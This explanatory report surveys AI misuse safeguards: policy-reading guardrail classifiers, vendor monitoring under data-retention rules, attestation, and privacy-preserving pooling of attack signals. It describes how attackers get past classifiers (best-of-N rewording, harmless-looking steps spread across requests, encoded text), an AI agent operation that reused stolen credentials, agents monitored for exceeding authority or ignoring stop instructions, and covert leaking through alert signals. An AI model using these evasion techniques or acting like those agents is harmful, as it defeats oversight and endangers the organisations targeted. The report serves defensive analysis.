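Uber's guardrail shows that a model can check requests against a written policy quickly if it doesn't write out its reasoning. The guardrail is an ordinary open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. It reads the lists of permitted and forbidden requests and answers with a single token. About 93% of each input is the same policy text, so the system stores and reuses its computations for that part. On one processor, 90% of checks finished within about 60 milliseconds.

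The best evidence that editing a policy works comes from the same guardrail. In the revision described earlier, staff reworded a list of permitted requests, which cut the share of bad messages the guardrail wrongly approved from 9.9% to 4.7%.

### Newer policy readers

Smaller models have since caught up with gpt-oss-safeguard on many tests. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), with 4 billion parameters, came out in June, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced a model with 3 billion in August. A site using Shieldstral phrases its rule as a yes-or-no question, and the model returns a score

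s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no measure how strongly it favours each answer. The site can set its own threshold on s.

The F1 scores below come from *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral's documentation for the model. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on a fixed list of harms, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a way to replace the model's definitions with a site's own.

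| Test | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Shieldstral | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest prompts | 87.3 | 88.1 | 84.4 | 74.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 84.1 | 72.2 | 51.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation test | 84.0 | 81.4 | 74.7 | 73.9 |
| Multilingual prompts (RTP-LX) | 83.9 | 70.3 | 86.1 | 43.9 |

No model scores best on every test, and a site that works in several languages might choose a different model from one that works only in English. These tests also cover common harms rather than a site's own rules. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 91.3 on a separate test of closely related categories, such as violence and kidnapping, but Mistral designed that test and language models wrote the examples.

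In an example from NVIDIA's documentation that is close to a hospital's problem, the company's model flags a question about supplements for lowering cholesterol under the default rules but allows it under a custom policy that permits general health advice. Reasoning didn't reliably help with custom policies. It raised the score for a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73. A site should try the model with and without reasoning on its own test set.

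Hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, and so does the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, according to the trade publication TechInformed. Departments can also share one model. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system that accepts a different list of harms and a different sensitivity with each request, so a toxicology service could have looser rules on poisons than the billing office.

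*Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* says that Mistral offers no hosted version of the model, so every customer has to run Shieldstral on its own machines. Mistral therefore gets no live traffic from operating the model, and trained it on public and generated data. The results suggest that a vendor can build a competitive general classifier without telemetry from the classifier itself, though each customer still has to test how well it handles local prompts.

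### Retraining locally

A site may want to retrain its classifier when errors persist even after staff have worded the policy carefully. Few isolated sites have the high-end processors and the models that write training data that Sangfor uses. Microsoft's engineers considered fine-tuning a small general-purpose model for their disconnected site but judged that it needed too much computing power.

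Much simpler classifiers are cheap to run. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) estimates that two types that run on ordinary processors cost $0.17 and $2.77 per million requests at cloud prices. However, a combination of two small models reached an F1 of only 0.48 to 0.57 on unfamiliar attacks, compared with 0.91 on attacks like those in its training data. A site could use such a model alongside the vendor's classifier, rather than as a replacement, to catch a pattern the site has already identified.

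Keeping local corrections separate from the vendor's classifier also makes updates simpler. If a site retrains the vendor's classifier, the next official version will not include those corrections, and staff will have to retrain again. They should keep the labelled examples, which remain useful whichever classifier they adopt.

Parts of the loop can run in seconds. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a second model checks answers before users see them. When it catches a harmful one, the system writes a new rule in about two seconds, and that rule screens later requests in 11 to 15 milliseconds. The guardrail can then stop attacks that the second model already recognises more quickly, but an attack that fools both models produces no rule. The experiments relied on OpenAI's online service, so an isolated site would need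 capable models of its own.

### Attacks that appear only elsewhere

With these methods, a site can fix most of its own false alarms and apply new rules within hours. It may do this better than the vendor, because its staff understand the prompts. But they can't write a rule against an attack that nobody there has seen, or train the classifier on it. A policy against helping with fraud covers fraudulent requests in any form, but the classifier still has to recognise them, and Mistral warns that Shieldstral is less reliable on encoded text.

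A site can reduce this weakness by listing what its assistant is for. If the assistant is for booking flights, an unrelated request can then be rejected even if staff have never seen that kind of attack. On Uber's benchmark, a list of forbidden requests caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of harmless requests outside an agent's purpose. The reworded list of permitted requests caught 97.0% of attacks and 93.5% of those harmless requests.

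That benchmark used known types of attack, so the 97% may not hold for new ones. The approach also works best for assistants with a narrow job. Doctors may reasonably ask a hospital's general assistant about almost anything, and an attacker can disguise a harmful request as ordinary clinical work.

### Who has the staff

A monthly update with 190 disputed prompts and an audit of 1,000 more would take about 20 hours of reading. Staff would also need time to write policies, maintain test sets and run practice attacks. The work requires different kinds of knowledge. An engineer can run two classifiers side by side, but it may take a pharmacist to judge which one was right about a dose.

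Large banks, defence agencies and big hospital groups already employ security teams that could probably do all of this except frequent retraining, if given time for the work and permission to read sensitive prompts. A small law firm or rural hospital is unlikely to have anyone who can. It could reasonably limit itself to installing signed updates, collecting staff reports and occasionally editing a short policy, and pay a contractor with the necessary clearance to run the audits. Several small hospitals could share one contractor, who would work at each site in turn without removing any prompts.

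## Safety monitoring on data the customer keeps

A customer that can't let a vendor's staff read its prompts may still let the vendor's software read them. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system in which the customer keeps its prompts and responses in storage it controls, and automated monitoring searches them there for signs of misuse. Both systems came out of a dispute that began in June, when Anthropic told customers with zero data retention (ZDR) that it would have to store their data if they wanted to use its most capable models.

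### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic said it would keep all prompts and responses from these "Mythos-class" models, and from future models at least as capable, for 30 days. The rule applied whether customers used them directly or through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything other than safety.

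The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode agreements these organisations had already negotiated and that they could not opt out. Anthropic's other models stayed on the old terms, so a company could avoid having its data stored only by using a less capable model.

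Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys.

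On 10 June, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relayed reports that, despite these limits, Microsoft was restricting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. According to Free Press Journal, Microsoft blocked the model in its internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but left other Claude models available because they were under ZDR. Microsoft also sells access to Claude through its own cloud.

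Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a September report that several large companies had limited which models their employees could use, and for which tasks, because they feared that AI companies would train models on their intellectual property. Both vendors say they don't do this by default with business customers' data, so the companies fear more than the vendors' terms allow. But both vendors also collect metadata about how customers use their products, and it is hard to find out exactly what it contains.

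In a risk report published in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It said the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted this passage the following week, when OpenAI announced that it had found a way to keep offering ZDR.

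### Attacks spread over many requests

Both companies see the same problem with ordinary zero data retention (ZDR). The vendor discards the content of each request after a safety classifier checks it, so no system can compare a request with earlier ones.

Anthropic's first example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets through. Suppose that each variation has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

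1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 0.92

A classifier with no memory evaluates an attacker's 500 attempts separately. Monitoring that compares the attempts could detect the repetition after 20 of them, when the attacker's chance of having succeeded is still only about 10%. The vendor could then suspend the account.

Other attacks consist of steps that look harmless individually. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is common in ordinary security work, but together they may indicate a planned break-in.

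Some invented figures show how much the combination can help. Suppose 5% of harmless accounts ask about software weaknesses in a given month, 5% about remote access and 5% about what security tools detect, while 80% of attackers ask each kind of question. An alarm triggered by one kind of question would catch 80% of attackers but flag 500 of every 10,000 harmless accounts. An alarm that required all three would catch about 51% of attackers. If harmless accounts asked each kind of question independently of the others, it would flag only one or two of the 10,000.

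In practice the three questions are related, because a company's own security staff ask all of them in a normal week. If 100 of the harmless accounts belong to security staff, the alarm will flag about 100 accounts instead of one or two. Monitoring across requests therefore tends to concentrate false alarms on a few professions. To clear them, someone has to read the conversations or know the person's job.

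There is good evidence that attackers spread their work out. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an operation targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The report's cases involve Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models (Anthropic, 2026), which the retention rule does not cover. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that such attacks exist than that ZDR customers' use of Mythos-class models is a major source of them.

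Anthropic's best argument for including trusted customers in safety monitoring is that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials belonging to business customers. A criminal who logs in as an employee of a law firm is covered by the firm's privacy terms, so a vendor that discards the firm's traffic also discards the evidence of the intrusion.

A 30-day memory can still miss slow attacks. If an attacker takes four steps, 12 days apart, the attack lasts 36 days and no 30-day window contains all four steps. A longer window would catch slower attackers, but customers would have to keep more sensitive data.

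### Why customers objected

Some customers worried about who might read their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what the company heard from more than 100 organisations. Many work under rules about who may see information such as privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should sometimes look at a flagged conversation, but it had to be one of their own staff, who already had the training and clearance.

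Other objections would remain even if nobody at Anthropic looked at the data. A company that gives another firm its data to store may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts with them. It would also have to check that the firm meets the company's internal rules for storing and auditing such data.

Keeping a second copy of the data also creates another place where it can be exposed. A hospital that sends 10,000 prompts a day under a 30-day retention rule has about 300,000 of them in someone else's storage at any time. Thieves could steal that copy, an employee could leak it, or a court could order the vendor to hand it over. In its launch notice, as quoted on Hacker Neus, a forum mirror, Amazon warned customers who used Fable 5 through its Bedrock service that retained data would leave Amazon's security boundary. Under Anthropic's current policy, Bedrock customers' retained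 data stays with Amazon. This avoids one transfer, but Amazon still holds a copy.

Forrester also worried that the 30-day window matched a White House order on sharing new models with the government, bringing safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" close together. This concern seems weak, because the order covered voluntary access to models before release, not access to customers' prompts.

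The strictest privacy position is that nobody should store prompts. The developers of OpenPCC, a standard for private cloud computing, argue in a Cloud Security Alliance post that this is the only way to guarantee that prompts are safe from theft, leaks and subpoenas. They also want users to be anonymous. A vendor that followed both principles could still screen each request, but it couldn't tell whether 500 near-identical prompts came from the same person.

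Better engineering can't completely remove this conflict of aims. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. OpenAI and Anthropic changed who keeps that memory.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Existing checks still judge each request individually. The content then stays on infrastructure the customer controls, where OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. These systems look for people misusing the model and for agents that exceed their authority, such as by continuing after a user has told them to stop.

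When the systems flag content, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives a safety signal with only the category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff cannot see the content, even after a flag. As under ordinary ZDR, the exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires OpenAI to report. To appeal or explain, a customer can investigate in its own records and choose what to share.

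OpenAI also described a version for content stored on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Its documentation now lists a similar option called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off". OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, with no human review unless the law requires it. The description of this option does not include the promise that only the customer holds the keys.

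The difference matters because customers may not always get to choose. If OpenAI withdraws ZDR from a customer for a particular model, it can apply Private Retention instead. A customer that needs its data to stay in its own storage should therefore ask what would happen if ZDR were withdrawn. The customer must also set up the storage and meet OpenAI's technical requirements, which will be easier for a bank than for a small law firm.

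### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, thirteen days after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) alongside Fable 5.1. It had worked on the design with customers, including a group that has the security chiefs of the largest US banks among its members. EFS wasn't ready, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

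This was a substantial concession, because Anthropic had said in August that retention was essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. In September it agreed to go without that detection for some customers until the replacement arrived. It may have judged that these customers posed little risk for a few months. But it had also warned in August about competitors that did not follow its rule, and one of them had just announced an alternative.

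The public beta followed in late November, when *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. In practice, the data is stored in the customer's account with a cloud service such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who has access, and pays for the storage. Once the data reaches that account, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.

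Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, for stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case, which the customer can collect from its storage or feed into the software its security team already uses. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. To see what happened, the customer's staff have to look up the conversations in their own records.

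For Claude on Amazon Bedrock and for deployments that Google manages, the cloud company rather than Anthropic operates the safeguards, including monitoring, and all the data stays within the cloud company's environment. This suits a bank that already trusts Amazon with its records, but it means Anthropic learns about monitoring errors less directly.

The table compares the three arrangements. The column for Private Safety Processing describes the version in which the customer stores the content.

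| | 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or a cloud partner | The customer | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or a partner, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What reads the content | Anthropic's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic or a cloud partner |
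| Which vendor staff can read it | A few approved reviewers | None, except for suspected child abuse images | None |
| What the customer gets | Access logs, if eligible | Full alerts | Safety Cases |
| What the vendor gets | Content and flags | Category and severity | Not specified in the announcement |

Some coverage, such as the headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), overstated Anthropic's retreat. As The Stack noted, customers who use EFS must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The 30-day rule also still applies to ZDR organisations that have not received notice that they are eligible for the new terms.

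The requirement has even spread to Anthropic's programme that gives approved customers more freedom to use Claude for cybersecurity work. Participants must allow data retention unless they have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models, and those who join through Amazon Bedrock must use EFS.

### Checking what the software does

Under both systems, software that the customer did not write reads the customer's most sensitive records. *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, calls this the catch in EFS, because Anthropic still reads the data even though the customer stores it. Wells Fargo, which helped shape EFS, considers it acceptable for the bank to keep custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection.

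Whether that is acceptable depends on what the software can send out. The customer loses little privacy if it can send only a category and a severity, but a faulty update that made it attach the prompt as well would return the customer to its position in June. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported in August that the technical detail was not yet public, and Gogia thought the system would be harder to verify than to build.

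Confidential computing is one way for customers to verify such a claim. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts the data it uses in memory. *How Confidential Computing Works* explains that even an administrator with full control of the machine can't read what is inside.

The customer also needs to know which program is running there. Remote attestation provides the evidence, typically in these steps:

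1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads.
2. The customer sends the processor a random number.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key protected by the chip.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version it has approved.
5. If they match, the customer releases the key that decrypts the stored prompts.

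The random number shows that the reply is new rather than a recording of an earlier one.

A hash identifies a program but does not show what it does. Someone has to read the code to learn that, but a vendor has good reason not to publish its misuse detector, since attackers would study it. An independent auditor could examine the code in confidence and then publish the hash of the approved version.

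The customer could also restrict what leaves the protected area. Eight categories and four severity levels allow 32 possible signals, so each signal can carry at most 5 bits of information. A malicious program that tried to leak a 16-digit card number by choosing which signals to send would need at least 11 of them. A sudden run of false alerts would be easier to notice than a hidden copy of a file. However, the timing of the signals could also carry some information.

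Attestation slows updates, including fixes, because each new version of the monitoring software has a new hash, and a careful customer would want someone to examine that version before releasing the key. Tetali's talk in *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates among the open problems with such designs, along with appeals and incident handling.

Tetali leads a privacy infrastructure team at OpenAI, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for running AI models inside trusted hardware. Both companies therefore know the technique well, but neither said in its announcement that its monitoring uses it. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing. A vendor's own description is useful to a customer's engineers, but it can't replace an independent test, and none appears to have been published for either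 system. The public doesn't yet know how many attacks the systems catch, how many false alarms they raise, or whether content ever leaks into the signals.

### Detection without learning

In June, Anthropic wanted the stored data to defend against complex and novel attacks and to "identify and reduce false positives". EFS is designed for the first purpose. It keeps the content long enough to compare requests, and the automated systems can read all of it. Reducing false positives is now largely the customer's job. Anthropic says that people who review flags add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but under EFS those people work for the customer.

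Suppose a bank's security team uses Claude to test the bank's own systems, and the monitoring mistakes the test for an attack.

If Anthropic stores the data, an approved reviewer can open the conversation, see that the test was probably authorised and mark the flag as wrong. Engineers can then write similar harmless examples, retrain the classifier and release a version that makes fewer such mistakes at every bank.

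With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees a signal that might amount to "cyber, high severity", the same signal it would see for a real break-in. The bank can show OpenAI the conversation to prove the flag was wrong. It has a strong reason to do so if OpenAI is about to suspend its account, but little reason if the flag has no consequences. OpenAI will therefore tend to learn about the false alarms that led to enforcement, while the rest stay in customers' records.

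With EFS, the Safety Case goes to the bank, whose analyst recognises the test and closes the case. Anthropic's announcement describes no procedure for sending that verdict back, and Pogorelec reports that the stored content is not used to train models or classifiers. The bank knows the monitoring was wrong, but the same mistake can recur the next time the team runs a test.

If 50 banks each had 20 false alarms of this kind a month, and each alarm took half an hour to clear, their staff would together spend 500 hours a month on a mistake that one retrained classifier might have fixed.

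A customer could send the vendor a verdict on each alert without sharing the conversation that triggered it. If customers rejected 30 of 40 high-severity cyber alerts, the vendor would know that only a quarter were correct. It could raise the threshold, but this would also let more attacks through. To fix the error, its engineers need to know what the 30 conversations had in common, which the verdicts don't show. A one-sentence explanation from the customer, such as "these were authorised tests of our own network", might be enough for them to write training examples.

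### Finding an attack that raised no alert

Missed attacks are harder to deal with, because no one opens a case. Even the 30-day rule offers only limited help, because Anthropic's reviewers can't browse stored conversations freely, and flagged content is the main example in its policy of what they may open. If no automated system recognised an attack, the conversation would probably be deleted before a reviewer read it.

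Stored content lets a vendor check past traffic for newly discovered attacks. If a researcher discovers a jailbreak on 20 November, the vendor can add it to its monitoring and search the previous 30 days of traffic for earlier uses. Under ordinary ZDR, the vendor has no stored traffic to search. But the search doesn't require anyone at the vendor to read the traffic, so it could work just as well on data in customers' own storage. A bank might then learn that someone had used the jailbreak on its systems two weeks before the researcher discovered it.

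But the vendor must first discover the jailbreak elsewhere. It can still study consumer conversations and traffic from businesses on default terms, hire testers, and read public forums. However, these sources are unlikely to reveal an attack designed for one bank's loan records or one hospital's prescribing system.

Automated review could narrow this gap. According to OpenAI's documentation for one service, Private Retention may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. If the sample includes requests that no classifier flagged, a slower and more capable model could check them and count the likely misses. Without human reviewers like Uber's, however, the vendor couldn't tell which model was right when the two disagreed, and it wouldn't learn of attacks that both missed.

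The vendor could also train on customers' data without anyone reading it. Piet and colleagues' detector improved for months by learning from its own classifications, so this is technically possible for attacks that change gradually. Anthropic rules out training on EFS data, which is a reasonable concession to customers because a classifier trained on a patient's conversation might reveal parts of it even if no person had read it.

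Compared with ordinary ZDR, both new systems add detection and take nothing away from the vendor, because ZDR customers already contributed almost nothing to learning. Vendors do lose a source of corrected labels that the 30-day rule gave them, from the industries where they have the least data. Anthropic had that source for less than three months before it offered eligible customers a way out of the rule, and it has not published figures on how much those labels improved its classifiers.

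### Who acts on an alert

An alert is useful only if someone responds to it, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says regulated firms must now staff the alert queue themselves. Gogia made a similar point about OpenAI's system, in which the customer keeps the evidence and the vendor keeps only the alert. To reconstruct an attack months later, a customer must have kept suitable records itself.

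A large bank already has people who investigate alerts at any hour, and they may do it better than the vendor could because they can find out whether an employee was authorised to run a test. A small clinic may have nobody who knows what to do with a Safety Case that arrives on a Saturday night. In July, a reviewer at Anthropic might have noticed that someone had stolen the clinic's credentials, but with fully automated review, the warning could go unread in the clinic's own storage.

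Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with stolen credentials or a dishonest employee, but if the organisation itself is the attacker, the alert goes to the people responsible. OpenAI's signal guards against this because OpenAI can suspend an account based on category and severity, even if the customer stays silent. But OpenAI would have to decide without seeing the evidence, and the customer could claim that the alert was false.

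Anthropic has other protections against a dishonest customer. Classifiers still screen each request, and under ordinary ZDR agreements Anthropic keeps their results to enforce its policies. It also decides which organisations are eligible. These measures should stop an obvious criminal from signing up for EFS and asking for a weapon design in plain words. They are weaker against a respectable company that spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, the kind of misuse Anthropic introduced retention to catch.

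### Sites without a connection

Both systems need a network connection, because the vendor or its cloud partner runs the model and its monitoring software must reach the customer's storage. An air-gapped site can't use either system. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can't use them either, unless it builds something similar.

An isolated site can copy the basic method, because it already holds all the content. It could keep 30 days of prompts, group them by user and have a slower model examine each group. At a site with 500 users and 10,000 prompts a day, each group would average about 600 prompts. Staff would probably look for different threats than a public service does, such as an employee who gradually extracts records or a document that contains hidden instructions for the model.

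The site would have to decide for itself what a suspicious sequence looks like. Anthropic and OpenAI can base their patterns on attacks against many customers, but a single site may never have been attacked. The site would also create a detailed record of what each employee asked over the past month. A hospital that refuses to give a vendor such a record should be equally careful about which of its own managers can open it.

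## Pooling signals from many sites without pooling prompts

A hospital that maintains its own classifier can learn from its own mistakes, but not from an attack that has so far hit only other hospitals. Hospitals could warn each other if they could share something less revealing than prompts. Researchers have tried sharing trained classifiers, counts, scrambled fingerprints of attacks and summaries of what people ask. Most of this work is still experimental, and the systems companies run in production mainly describe ordinary use rather than attacks.

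### Averaging classifiers

In federated learning, a coordinator sends every site the same classifier. Each site trains its copy on its own labelled prompts and returns only the new weights, the numbers that determine the classifier's verdicts. The coordinator averages them, and sites with more data count for more:

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is the set of weights from site k, n_k is the number of prompts that site trained on, and n is the total across all sites. If a hospital with 300 prompts returns a value of 2 for one weight and a clinic with 100 prompts returns 6, the new value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. The coordinator sends out the averaged classifier and the next round begins.

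*Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (Jayathilaka, 2025) applies this method to detecting prompt injection, text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. Three simulated sites held 203, 101 and 103 prompts, with different mixtures of attacks and harmless text. After ten rounds of averaging that gave each site equal weight, the detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly. But a detector trained on all the prompts in one place also got a perfect score, so the test was too easy to show whether federated training reduces accuracy. The paper does not report how well a detector trained at each site alone would have done.

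Content moderation offers better evidence that sites gain from pooling. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) describes FedMod, a system for independently run social media servers, each with only a few labelled posts. The servers exchange model weights directly, and each searches for similar servers. Compared with models that each server trained alone, FedMod improved detection of harmful posts by 12.69%, to an average F1 of 0.71 out of 1. The gain is useful, but that score would still be weak for a safety classifier.

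Finding similar partners matters because an average across dissimilar sites can suit none of them. *PROTEAN* (2026), a study of federated systems that detect network intrusions, notes that attack patterns often differ drastically between organisations, which makes pooled training less effective. A children's hospital might gain more from averaging with two other children's hospitals than with 49 banks.

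### Adding up counts that nobody can read

If sites only want to know how common an attack is, they can share counts instead of classifiers. Secure aggregation lets them compute the total without revealing any site's individual count.

Suppose a hospital has seen an attack 7 times. Its software picks a random number below 1,000, say 412, and sends it to one server. It sends 595 to a second server, because 412 + 595 = 1,007, which leaves 7 after dropping the thousands. Each number alone looks random. Every other site does the same, each server adds up the numbers it has received, and the two servers combine their sums. Dropping the thousands again gives the total for all sites, if that total is below 1,000.

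The method fails if the two servers' operators share what they receive. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can also enrol fake participants. If 49 of 50 participants are fake, the attacker knows their counts and can subtract them from the total to learn the hospital's count.

An exact total can reveal a site's count even if everyone is honest. If the total is 37 with a hospital included and 30 without it, the hospital's count was 7. To prevent this, somebody has to add a small error to the total.

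### Fifty sites and one new attack

Differential privacy specifies how wrong the answer must be. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one contributor's data. A method M satisfies the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the contributor's real data as with the alternative. The term δ allows for a very small chance that this limit fails.

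Suppose that 5 of 50 sites have seen a new attack. Each site reports one bit, yes or no, with ε = 1.

If the sites trust nobody, each can randomise its own answer. It tells the truth with probability e / (e + 1), about 0.73, and otherwise reports the opposite. Even if no site has seen the attack, about 13.4 of the 50 will say yes. With 5 attacked sites, the expected number rises only to 15.8. If Y sites say yes, the estimated number of attacked sites is

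(Y − 50 × 0.269) / 0.462

This estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is about 6.8, larger than the 5 it is trying to detect.

If the sites trust an aggregator, they can send it their true answers. The aggregator adds them up and adds one random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. One site can change the total by at most 1, so a scale of 1/ε = 1 is enough. The random number then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4.

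The table shows what happens if the sites raise an alarm whenever the estimate reaches 2.5.

| | Each site randomises its answer | A trusted aggregator adds noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Chance of a false alarm if no site was attacked | 36% | 4% |
| Chance of missing the attack if 5 sites were | 35% | 4% |

Only the second alarm is good enough to act on. Randomised answers would also work with many more participants. If 500 of 5,000 sites had seen the attack, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 68, so the attack would stand out clearly. But hospitals and banks that run private AI systems are more likely to form a group of 50 than one of 5,000.

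The sites can also avoid relying on one aggregator. Cheu and colleagues describe systems in which each participant adds a little noise before secure aggregation, so the total has about as much noise as a trusted aggregator would have added.

### Fingerprints of attacks

A count can show that an attack is spreading only if the sites already agree on what to count. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) addresses the earlier step of checking whether a suspicious prompt found by one service resembles any that other services have received. The three researchers work at Microsoft, where privacy rules can stop one AI service from sharing prompts with another.

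BinaryShield first removes names, account numbers and similar details from the prompt, then converts the rest into an embedding. It keeps only the sign of each number, which gives a string of bits, and randomly flips some of the bits in the same way the 50 sites randomised their answers. Other services compare this fingerprint with those of prompts in their own logs and report only how many matched.

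With a privacy budget of 2 per bit, the system flips about 92 of 768 bits. It matched attacks to paraphrased versions with an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for an older fingerprinting method. But adding privacy quickly reduced accuracy. In a search through 50,000 prompts, the system ranked the right match first 44% of the time with a budget of 1, compared with 86% for embeddings without privacy protection.

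The budget is also less strict than it appears, because a budget of 2 for each of 768 bits could add up to 1,536 for the whole prompt, far too high to guarantee useful privacy. Removing names and losing detail may still make a prompt hard to recover, but Gill and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could recover one. A hospital should therefore treat a fingerprint as sensitive data.

### Summaries of what people ask

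Counts and fingerprints start from a known question or a known attack. Usage summaries can reveal patterns that nobody was looking for.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this purpose. Claude summarised each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software grouped similar summaries and dropped groups with too few users. Claude then described each remaining group and removed any description that still contained private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

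Anthropic used Clio to find errors in its safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and staff looked for groups where the ratings and the classifiers' flags disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes.

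But for the safety work, Anthropic turned off two of Clio's privacy protections, the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff could trace results to accounts. Anthropic also excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Clio therefore shows that summaries can expose a classifier's misses, but not that they can do so while keeping every user anonymous.

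Clio's ordinary protections had no mathematical guarantee either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio by planting conversations designed to draw a target's private details into a summary. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic conversations they targeted. The attack's confident answers were almost always right.

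Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

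Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know when Anthropic was sampling and the planted text would have to survive random selection and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that users' privacy then depends on the attack being inconvenient. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a service with enormous traffic. It would be much weaker for 50 hospitals that pooled their data on a fixed monthly schedule, because an insider at one of them would know when to plant conversations, and those conversations would be more likely to be selected from the much smaller pool.

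### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Google has developed systems that offer the kind of guarantee Clio lacked. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, proposed one that works as follows:

1. It converts each conversation into an embedding and finds the centres of common topics with a noisy clustering method.
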